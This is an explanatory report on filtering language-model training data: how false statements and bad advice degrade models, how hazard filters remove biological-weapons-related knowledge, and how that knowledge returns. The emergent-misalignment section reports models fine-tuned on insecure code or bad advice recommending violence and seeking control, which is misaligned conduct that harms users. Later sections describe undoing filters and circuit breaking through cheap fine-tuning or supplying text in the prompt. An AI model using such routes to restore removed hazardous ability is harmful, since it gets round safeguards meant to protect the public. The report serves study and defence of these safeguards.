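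The models then answered questions in a guessing game that their training had never mentioned. A simple program must pick a country's capital from eight cities on a board, using the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four named cities. The questions form an error-correcting code, so the program can still find the capital if any one answer is wrong.

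In direct tests, the models favored the false capital over the true one in 96–100% of cases. In the game, their answers led to the false capital in only 3–21% of rounds, which was 2 to 14 percentage points more often than for the controls. The models were less thoroughly misled than the direct tests suggest. But overall accuracy fell by 3 to 26 points, more than the increase in false capitals can explain. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B fell from 88% to 62%, while its answers led to the false capital only 10 points more often. Most of the extra mistakes led to other cities. That can happen when some of the seven answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, and the best match for the mixture is a third city, such as Madrid.

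A general exam would not have revealed this either. One model trained on false capitals lost 4.4 points on MMLU, but an otherwise identical model trained on true capitals lost 4.1, so little of the drop can be attributed to the false data.

Training a model on the truth may not undo the effects of earlier false training data. Tian and Rizoiu tested this correction in three runs with one model, which had first been trained on false statements in place of the true ones. The corrected model favored the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that received the same correction without having learned the falsehoods scored 88%. The corrected model had not gone back to the false capitals, which accounted for only 25 of 825 rounds. It answered "true" about half the time whether or not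 that was right, so its answers were uninformative.

This collapse is probably a worst case. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web, accuracy after correction was 83%. In Llama and Gemma models, the corrective training made decisions worse even when the model had never learned a falsehood, so results from those models can't show whether the false training had a lasting effect. Leaving the falsehoods out of later training didn't remove them, and one set of models gave the false city slightly more often after further training that didn't mention the countries concerned.

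A second experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on text that included 100 passages based on the posts, less than 2% of the total, and prompted it to write accounts of the fires. The model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Only seven of the 15 included the figure 183.

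They then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described 24 "arrests for arson" led to the arson story in 58% of responses. Passages that gave the number 183 but described charges never did. The samples are small and cover a single rumor, but they suggest a problem for accuracy filters. A checker that compares figures with police records would accept the passage with the correct number, 24, even though its wording teaches the model the false story.

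### True statements that make a model less accurate

Training on accurate text can leave a model less truthful than training on some other text would. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned three models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some of the training text came from Wikipedia, and some the models had written themselves.

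The researchers split the texts into single claims and applied two filters. One kept the claims that the matching Wikipedia article supports. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether a claim is true. The researchers treat this estimate as a measure of what the model "believes". They also kept the texts equally long, since shorter answers tend to contain a smaller proportion of errors. The results for one model, Mistral-7B, on biographies were as follows.

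| Fine-tuning text | Which claims it kept | Correct claims in the model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 30% |
| Wikipedia | Opening claims, all assumed true | 55% |
| Wikipedia | Claims the probe accepted | 67% |
| Model's own | Random selection | 53% |
| Model's own | Claims Wikipedia supports | 70% |
| Model's own | Claims the probe accepted | 77% |

The probe gave the best result even though the claims it accepted were less accurate than those checked against Wikipedia. Using the probe to discard claims from Wikipedia, nearly all of them presumably true, also raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. The likely explanation is that the model can't connect an unfamiliar fact with anything it has already learned, so training on such facts teaches it to make confident statements about people it has no information about.

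Checking facts is still useful. Among the texts the model wrote itself, keeping only what Wikipedia supports gave 70% accuracy, compared with 53% for a random selection. The probe also depended on fact-checking, because the researchers trained it on claims they had already compared with Wikipedia. A good part of the gain over the original model came from making fewer claims. The original made about 63 claims per biography and almost never declined to answer, while the best version made about 10 and declined 29% of the time.

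The result applies to fine-tuning, where the model already has most of its knowledge and is mainly learning how to use it. In pretraining, every fact is unfamiliar at first, so filtering out unfamiliar facts would leave the model nothing to learn.

### Wrong advice and wider misbehavior

Fine-tuning on wrong advice in one field can also make a model behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of harmful answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance. Other teams found the same effect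 with incorrect medical advice. Harmless versions of the same training sets do not produce comparable misbehavior, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).

In the latest large replication, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. Control models, trained on the same questions with good answers, showed almost no effect. Models with the same overall rate of misbehavior could differ greatly in what they did wrong. Earlier work they cite found that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice leads to directly harmful recommendations.

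The effect is more common with some models and types of training than others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code showed it in both of their runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misbehavior appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task, and stopping training before it appeared preserved 93% of the learning on average. The effect was even more strongly linked to model size in medical fine-tuning, where early stopping prevented untruthfulness from spreading in only two-thirds of cases.

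Falsehood itself doesn't seem to cause the misbehavior. Training on insecure code also produces it, though the code makes no false claim, and the effect largely disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security course. The model seems to learn something like the character of a person who would give bad advice. That would also explain why *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found more misbehavior when a fixed amount of bad data was spread over more fields, because wrong advice on different subjects has few facts in common but suggests the same kind of adviser.

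### Where an accuracy filter would help most

The results conflict less than they seem to if we measure falsehoods as a share of the text about each claim rather than of the whole corpus. For the exam questions that Mohri and colleagues checked, documents with the right answer outnumbered those with a wrong one by more than ten to one. Tian and Rizoiu gave their models a thousand false statements about each country late in training, in some cases with nothing to contradict them. The medical misinformation in the study by Alber and colleagues was a tiny part of the corpus but probably a much larger part of the text about the same claims.

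Junk data harms larger models less, but there is little evidence that the same is true of false data. In Krestnikov's experiments, accuracy stayed at 55–57% with random errors and almost exactly 50% with consistent ones as models grew from 418 million to 3 billion parameters, though even the largest of these is small by current standards. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on data containing wrong advice, the largest models were the most vulnerable.

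Developers who checked every document in a pretraining corpus would spend most of their effort on errors that do little harm. They would do better to look for claims that many documents repeat and few contradict, especially in medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone. Fine-tuning data deserves closer checking than web text, and it is small enough to check claim by claim. Developers would need to ask whether each claim is true, whether the model already learned it in pretraining, and what sort of adviser the answers as a whole would train the model to be.

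## How is true but hazardous knowledge found and removed?

A hazard filter usually runs on text that has already passed a quality filter, and this makes hazardous knowledge harder to remove. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford first trained models on ordinary FineWeb, but even the largest did badly on medical tests, so there was little medical ability to remove. To get models with some medical ability, they switched to FineWeb-Edu, where the quality filter had concentrated the medical knowledge that the hazard filter then had to remove.

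Hazardous text is still much easier to find than false text, because the filter only has to identify a page's topic. Several leading developers have said they filter pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found that no developer had explained precisely what it removed or how. The detailed public accounts come from research projects.

### Keywords first, then a classifier

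O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train a model that lacks knowledge related to biological weapons. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark on related but less dangerous material. Its makers also supply 24,453 papers containing the kind of knowledge that the biology questions test, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The first set were the filter's examples of what to remove, and the second set were its examples of what to keep.

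The first stage is a list of keywords. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text from 15,231 of the target papers. In a second pass, it checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers then dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178. Many of these are still terms biologists use every day, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

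A document with fewer than two listed terms goes straight into the training data, as 91.58% of the pretraining documents did. The rest can go to a second stage, a classifier with about 400 million parameters. Nearly all the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers. The same knowledge might appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so a language model rewrote many of the papers in those forms to give the classifier more varied examples. The classifier scores a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a higher threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

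The "strong" filter removes every document with at least two listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for annealing, a short final stage of pretraining on a mix richer in science. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

On labeled test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58%, or 44% when the test included web pages. More than a third of the test documents were on the target subject, a far higher share than on the web, so precision in real use must be lower. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure precision on the corpus because labeling enough of it would have been too much work. If the 0.94% that the lenient version removed is roughly the share on the target subject, only about one in nine of the documents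 that the strong filter removed were on that subject.

A small random sample of what the weak filter removed includes a report on oil prices that mentions a new coronavirus variant, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The classifier reviewed all three and still rejected them, presumably because its threshold was so low.

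The full two-stage pipeline added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Writing the synthetic examples took about half of that, and scanning the documents added only about a quarter of a percent. A larger model trained on the same text would need no more filtering, so the percentage would fall. An accuracy filter that used a large fact-checking model would take far more computation.

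### Choosing a classifier and a threshold

In Anthropic's project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chen and colleagues compared six ways to score a document, some of them variants of one another. The method that needs the least compute measures how densely names from a list of sensitive ones appear in a document. Another uses slightly more compute to run a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. The method that needs the most compute has a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read each document along with a "constitution" that describes what counts as harmful. A much smaller model can also be fine-tuned on labeled examples to tell harmful documents from harmless ones.

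Another of the methods needs no explicit definition of harm. It uses a "canary" model that has learned from harmful documents, and compares how well this model and an ordinary one predict the text. If $\ell(x)$ is a model's average loss on document $x$, the score is

$$h(x) = \ell_{\text{ordinary}}(x) - \ell_{\text{canary}}(x)$$

A high score means the document is much more predictable to the canary, so it probably resembles the harmful examples. Since loss is the negative logarithm of probability, the score is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, much like the ratio behind the quality classifiers. Unlike in those classifiers, the reference set is the text to remove, not the text to keep.

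Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they generated some with Claude. Claude wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of Claude that doesn't refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. On these documents, the large model with a constitution reached an F1 score of 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model reached 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the entire pretraining corpus, so they used the small one. They also tried adding the large model as a second step after the small one, but this filtered worse than the small one alone.

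The threshold then sets the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Chen and colleagues trained models on data filtered at several thresholds and compared their scores on WMDP and on harmless tests. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. They chose a threshold of 0.939, which lowered the WMDP score without significantly lowering the score on any harmless test. Scores from different classifiers aren't on the same scale, so this number can't be compared directly with the 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used.

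Chen and colleagues also checked the filter's precision by reading samples of the flagged documents, and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. To learn how much the filter missed, someone would have to read a great many of the documents it kept, since hazardous ones are rare.

### Removing words instead of pages

A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, could do some basic French because a few of those documents contained bits of French. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the French in them or discard a lot of English with it.

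Rathi and Radford therefore built a filter that removes individual tokens. Their models were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, its closest neighbor. They compared two versions of the method. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. For a document with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, training normally minimizes the sum of the model's losses on every token. Masking changes the sum to

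$$-\sum_i m_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $m_i$ is 0 if token $i$ is medical and 1 otherwise. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The nurse had to insert the catheter before lunch", and the filter marks "insert the catheter" as medical. The model sees those words when it predicts "before lunch", but gets no training in producing them.

Replacement also swaps each medical token for a placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but a model may learn something about medical words by using them as context. Replacement prevents this but leaves gaps in sentences, and it proved harder than masking to undo by retraining.

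Either version needs a label for every token, and no such labels exist for trillions of tokens. Rathi and Radford produced them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable subject. Language models described each feature of an existing autoencoder and judged whether the description was medical, which left about 600 features. A token was labeled medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated any of the 600 features at all, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. With this step, the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can be labeled rather than only "catheter".

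Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers ran it on a sample and used the labels to train a classifier that takes little compute to run. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading forward and the other backward, because it may need the words on both sides of "virus" to tell whether it refers to a disease or a computer program. On web documents it reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a classifier built on the general-purpose model that O'Brien and colleagues used.

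Medical text was spread thinly across the corpus, and only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so removing the flagged documents would discard as much other text as medical text. At least 59% of all documents contained some medical tokens but were not flagged, so they would stay in. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at many filtering thresholds and found that, for the same drop in performance on medicine, removing tokens harmed performance on biology less than removing whole documents did.

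In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also compared the two methods with medicine as the target. One set of models was trained without the most strongly medical documents, which held 20% of the corpus's tokens. Another set was trained with 15% of tokens replaced, or 20% for the largest model. The table gives the increase in loss on correct exam answers relative to models trained on unfiltered text.

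| Parameters | Documents removed: medicine | Documents removed: biology | Tokens replaced: medicine | Tokens replaced: biology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Replacing tokens did about twice as much damage as removing documents, both to medicine and to the neighboring science of biology. With both methods, the loss on biology rose 24% to 35% as much as the loss on medicine. At these settings, token filtering looks stronger rather than more selective. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, because more documents would have to be removed to hurt medicine as much, and those extra documents might contain proportionally more biology.

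### When the labels are wrong

Even the best classifier in the study by Rathi and Radford disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$ and a share $r$ of its decisions are flipped, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

so flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases of this kind made the filter much less effective, while further errors on top of an already high rate mattered less. Real errors are less random than this. A classifier may repeatedly miss the same kind of passage, and the model then gets all the training it needs on that one subject.

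A poor classifier can still make a useful filter if the threshold is set for very high recall. The filter then removes nearly all of the target domain along with a lot of harmless text, and the model must learn the harmless subjects from what is left. Suppose the filter removes 99% of medical text and 40% of biology text. A medical fact that appeared 1,000 times now appears 10 times. A biology fact that appeared 1,000 times still appears 600 times, which was plenty for the small models that Gaber and colleagues tested. But a rarer biology fact drops from 50 appearances to 30, and the model may have only half learned it even without filtering.

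Rathi and Radford found that, given enough scale, stricter thresholds moved the models closer to the ideal of knowing biology but not medicine. The strict filters also made the models worse overall, and the largest model in this experiment had 521 million parameters. So the claim that a large enough model makes up for a bad classifier is partly an extrapolation.

Labels are likely to be worse for weapons than for medicine, since few people are qualified to write them. Token classifiers have an advantage when labels are poor. Rathi and Radford's token classifier was only slightly worse when they labeled whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of the text around it. A token classifier trained on the output of a weaker one also outperformed it, while a document classifier trained the same way did worse than the one it learned from.

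### A subject is not an ability

All of these classifiers were built to detect a subject, not to tell whether a document is true, so they probably remove false text on that subject as readily as accurate text. For example, the keyword list might well remove the article claiming that alcohol protects against COVID-19, which passed every step of FineWeb's pipeline, since discussion of the pandemic was a common reason for mistaken removals. But an article debunking the claim would be just as likely to be removed, and a developer who counted the first removal as a success against misinformation would have to count that loss too.

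A hazard filter does little harm if it removes false text about a dangerous subject. Leaving in text that helps a model acquire a dangerous ability is a more serious error, because such text may not mention the subject at all. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that they want to remove text that improves the ability, and that related knowledge is only a proxy for it. An ordinary guide to laboratory technique could contribute to a dangerous ability, and any classifier trained on weapons-related papers could classify it as harmless.

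An alternative is to measure each token's influence on the ability directly. *Bergson* (2026) presents a software library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, and describes a small test. The researchers took a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on strongly filtered data and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's target papers. They estimated how much each token contributed to the model's answers on WMDP's biology questions, removed the top 10%, and trained again. The model's loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

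Most of the tokens in the random 10% must also have come from the target papers, yet removing them made almost no difference. This suggests that a model learns most of a hazardous ability from a small share of the tokens in text on the subject, and that a topic filter removes the rest for little benefit. But the experiment compared the method with random removal, not with a topic classifier, and the dataset was tiny by pretraining standards. The method also needs questions that measure the ability, so it would miss text that supports an ability nobody thought to test.

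### Who draws the line in dual-use science

Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses, so someone has to decide which of it a filter should remove. O'Brien and colleagues say they don't address this problem and use WMDP as their target. One of WMDP's six biology topics is research on viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on what three sets of exam questions cover. Their definition includes virology and human physiology but leaves out epidemiology, psychiatry and pregnancy. This is harmless in an experiment, but the scope of a real hazard filter built this way would depend on whichever test its makers had available.

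Specialists might draw a much narrower line. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a test of which biology questions a model should refuse. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts and had to reach consensus on each one. The paper divides biological knowledge into three tiers and proposes excluding only the narrowest from training data, a "minute proportion" that could contribute to a catastrophe. The middle tier covers research with notable potential for misuse, which should be available to verified scientists through models with controlled access. Everything else should stay open to everyone, including general or widely known information about dangerous topics.

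Under this scheme, a filter that removes 8.42% of all documents is far too broad. But Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line", and a few hundred prompts aren't enough to set a classifier's cutoff for a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents. A narrow definition also makes filtering harder, because text just outside it closely resembles text inside it.

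Developers of AI models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of text have used a simpler rule, which is to leave out sequences from certain viruses. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of the genome model Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi), and that of the protein model ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. A developer can apply such a rule without a classifier if a database records which organism each sequence came from, a label that web pages lack. The rule excludes harmless viruses along with dangerous ones, but outsiders can see what it covers.

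So far, the people who build the filter usually decide for themselves what counts as hazardous. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues that relying entirely on self-regulation is probably inappropriate for new data on pathogens. It proposes government oversight in which researchers get quick decisions on how their data is classified and can appeal to a neutral arbiter. The three text pipelines have nothing comparable, so a scientist whose papers are filtered out will probably never know and has nobody to appeal to.

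A further objection is that the same pipeline can remove anything. A developer could suppress a political subject just by giving it different example documents. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* points out that keyword lists can delete particular facts or historical events, while classifiers based on language models can remove whole concepts or viewpoints. Other developers who train on a public dataset filtered this way will unknowingly pass on the gaps. This risk is a good reason to publish the definition of the target domain, even where publishing the removed documents would be dangerous, but it isn't a reason to leave weapons knowledge in.

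### Opposite thresholds

A precision of one in nine would be hard to justify in an accuracy filter, since scattered false statements mostly do little damage. It can be acceptable in a hazard filter if the documents wrongly removed are about oil prices and basketball, but the loss is much more serious if they are about immunology, which doctors and vaccine researchers need.

As models grow, quality filters should also become less strict and hazard filters stricter. Larger models cope better with imperfect text, and earlier work cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* recommends less aggressive quality filtering when computing power is plentiful. Larger models can also learn harmless subjects from whatever text a strict hazard filter leaves, and they may be able to learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that slip through. Rathi and Radford saw no sign of the latter, but their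 largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and they warn that filtering could become less effective again in much larger models.

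## What does removing hazardous knowledge achieve, and how can it return?

Filtering can leave a small model with almost no knowledge of a target subject, with little effect on its performance elsewhere. Clever prompting mostly fails to extract the knowledge because there is little in the model to extract. But anyone who has the missing text can supply it through further training or by pasting it into the prompt.

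### Scores near chance

O'Brien and colleagues trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text and others of the same size on filtered text, each on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model got about half of WMDP's biology questions right. The filtered models did clearly worse when given each question with its four possible answers, but they could still use clues in the options, such as their length. The researchers therefore also gave them each question alone and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. Their scores on common sense, reading comprehension and exam subjects outside biology showed no apparent decline.

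Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect at Anthropic, in a model whose size they describe only as medium. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on MMLU, code or prose. They report this as a 33% reduction, which sounds as if the model lost a third of its correct answers. But guessing scores 25% on these questions, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points:

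$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Subtracting the guessing score is reasonable because we wouldn't expect a filter to push a model below chance. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, so that its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. Then the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. With so little knowledge to remove, small errors in accuracy change the percentage reduction a lot. Shifting each accuracy by its stated margin of 0.4 points gives reductions between 25% and 41%. The experiment shows that the filter removed some hazardous knowledge selectively, but not how well it would work on a model that would otherwise know most of the answers.

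### Measuring ignorance in computing power

Rathi and Radford, who removed medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, measured the effect of filtering differently. If a filtered model used $C_f$ arithmetic operations in training, and an unfiltered model needs $C_b$ to predict medical text equally well, the slowdown is $C_f / C_b$. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed whole documents and over 7,000 when they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder.

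Differences of 30-fold and 7,000-fold in compute correspond to differences of only about 5.5-fold and 84-fold in model size. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million. Their smallest model had 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend line below the sizes they trained.

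Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Suppose the loss on medical text falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $C^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones, where $C$ is the computing used in training. Then

$$\text{slowdown} \propto C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

which keeps rising as long as $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, as it was in these experiments. The filtered models still got better at medicine as they grew, but the unfiltered ones improved faster.

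The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude judge the replies. Claude rated the token-filtered models' replies roughly 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

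The filtered models still answered questions, but some of their answers were false. One reply described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. The hazard filter had produced a model that makes fluent false statements, which an accuracy filter should prevent. Such statements may be acceptable when an attacker asks about weapons, but a filter that also removes related medical knowledge could result in patients being misled.

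Refusals are a better outcome, and filtered models can learn them. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary questions. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter roughly ten times less effective. Filtering only the final stage of pretraining, where the text is richest in science, would probably be much less effective than these figures suggest.

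These results all concern knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model doesn't need them to be toxic or to go along with a harmful request. In their tests, models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models.

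### Removing viruses from protein models

Protein language models predict amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as text models predict words. They suit a controlled test of filtering because researchers can find the viral sequences without a classifier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities and research groups trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026.

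Four filters were tried on about 50 million protein sequences, and each removed everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the data. The second covered virus families that infect any eukaryote (0.26%), and the third covered all viruses (0.88%). The broadest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones (4.77%).

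Filtering reduced the models' ability on viral proteins and almost nowhere else. When the models predicted hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by no more than 0.008. On viral proteins, the narrowest filter raised the loss by 0.102 in models with 650 million parameters, and the broadest raised it by 0.161. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences for about 1.6 times the effect, but the extra removals may still be worthwhile because they did so little harm elsewhere. Text filters, by contrast, reduce a model's ability in biology whenever they remove medicine.

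The researchers also compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory measurements. As with medicine, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. The loss on viral proteins was statistically significant only at the two largest sizes. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the average correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in those trained without viruses. For non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

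The damage varied widely between virus families, though. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three-quarters of the extra loss in the largest model trained without viruses. It was also the only family for which the mutation tests clearly showed damage, and some others showed almost none. The average across all viruses is therefore a poor guide to the damage for any particular virus.

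There is less evidence on ESM3 and Evo 2, the released models with similar exclusions. The open version of ESM3 became substantially worse at predicting viral mutations and only slightly worse at predicting other mutations, according to results that Maiwald and colleagues cite. Other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

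### The price of retraining

Maiwald and colleagues could make that comparison because they had trained a filtered and an unfiltered model at each size. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that one of the filters had removed, and counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computing recovery took for models trained with the broadest filter, on a group of viruses for which performance recovered slowly. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and the prices assume $4 per hour for an H100, a chip commonly used to train AI models.

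| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to recover | Approximate price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Pretraining the largest model took about 6,000 exaFLOPs, which would cost around $20,000 at the same rate, so an attacker could undo the filter for at most 0.4% of what the model cost to train. The procedure made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to someone who wants a model for viruses. These models also recovered their performance on proteins from viruses on official biosecurity lists, for about a third of the price in the table.

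The compute needed to restore the removed knowledge rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Part of the rise occurs simply because larger models use more compute per token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter model. If both needed the same number of tokens, the larger would need 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range of 14 to 24. At smaller sizes, though, the number of tokens needed also clearly rose, from 35 million to 150 million parameters and again from 150 million to 650 million.

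Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite in text models, where larger models needed less retraining as a share of pretraining, while in the protein models that share grew. But the protein models all trained on the same 315 billion tokens, whereas the larger text models had trained on more text than the smaller ones. If a model ten times as large needs three times as many tokens to recover, the share triples when the amount of pretraining data is fixed, but falls to three-tenths of its earlier value when that amount also grows tenfold. The two results may therefore reflect much the same behavior, though the models and the data differ too. An attacker has to do the total amount of retraining, which can be greater for a larger model even when the share is smaller.

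In the longest attack on text models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's target papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, so almost any disturbance can expose it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material.

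Filtering is much harder to undo than other methods, but the barrier is still low. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs less than $100 in computing, and they treat it as enough to undo the filter. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models resisted up to 10,000 training steps. They concede that this isn't very much, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

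Filtering also did not always have such a large lead. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, which trains a finished model to process text on the target subject as noise. They measured how many tokens of medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match the unfiltered one. The token-removal model needed 13 times as many as the RMU model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. The document filter had left medical passages scattered through the rest of the corpus, so its model probably had less to relearn.

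Data and skill may be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. The datasets and questions for WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues guess that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands. They published their filter but withheld the documents it removed. Data is barely a barrier for protein and genome models, since most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. The skill required is also falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists helping people remove safeguards from open biological models as one way language models add to the danger, and concludes that data filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

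### Text in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering removes facts about one subject, but not the general ability to read a passage and use it.

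Circuit breaking worked much better here, and models with it struggled even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to several other attacks. But every combination failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

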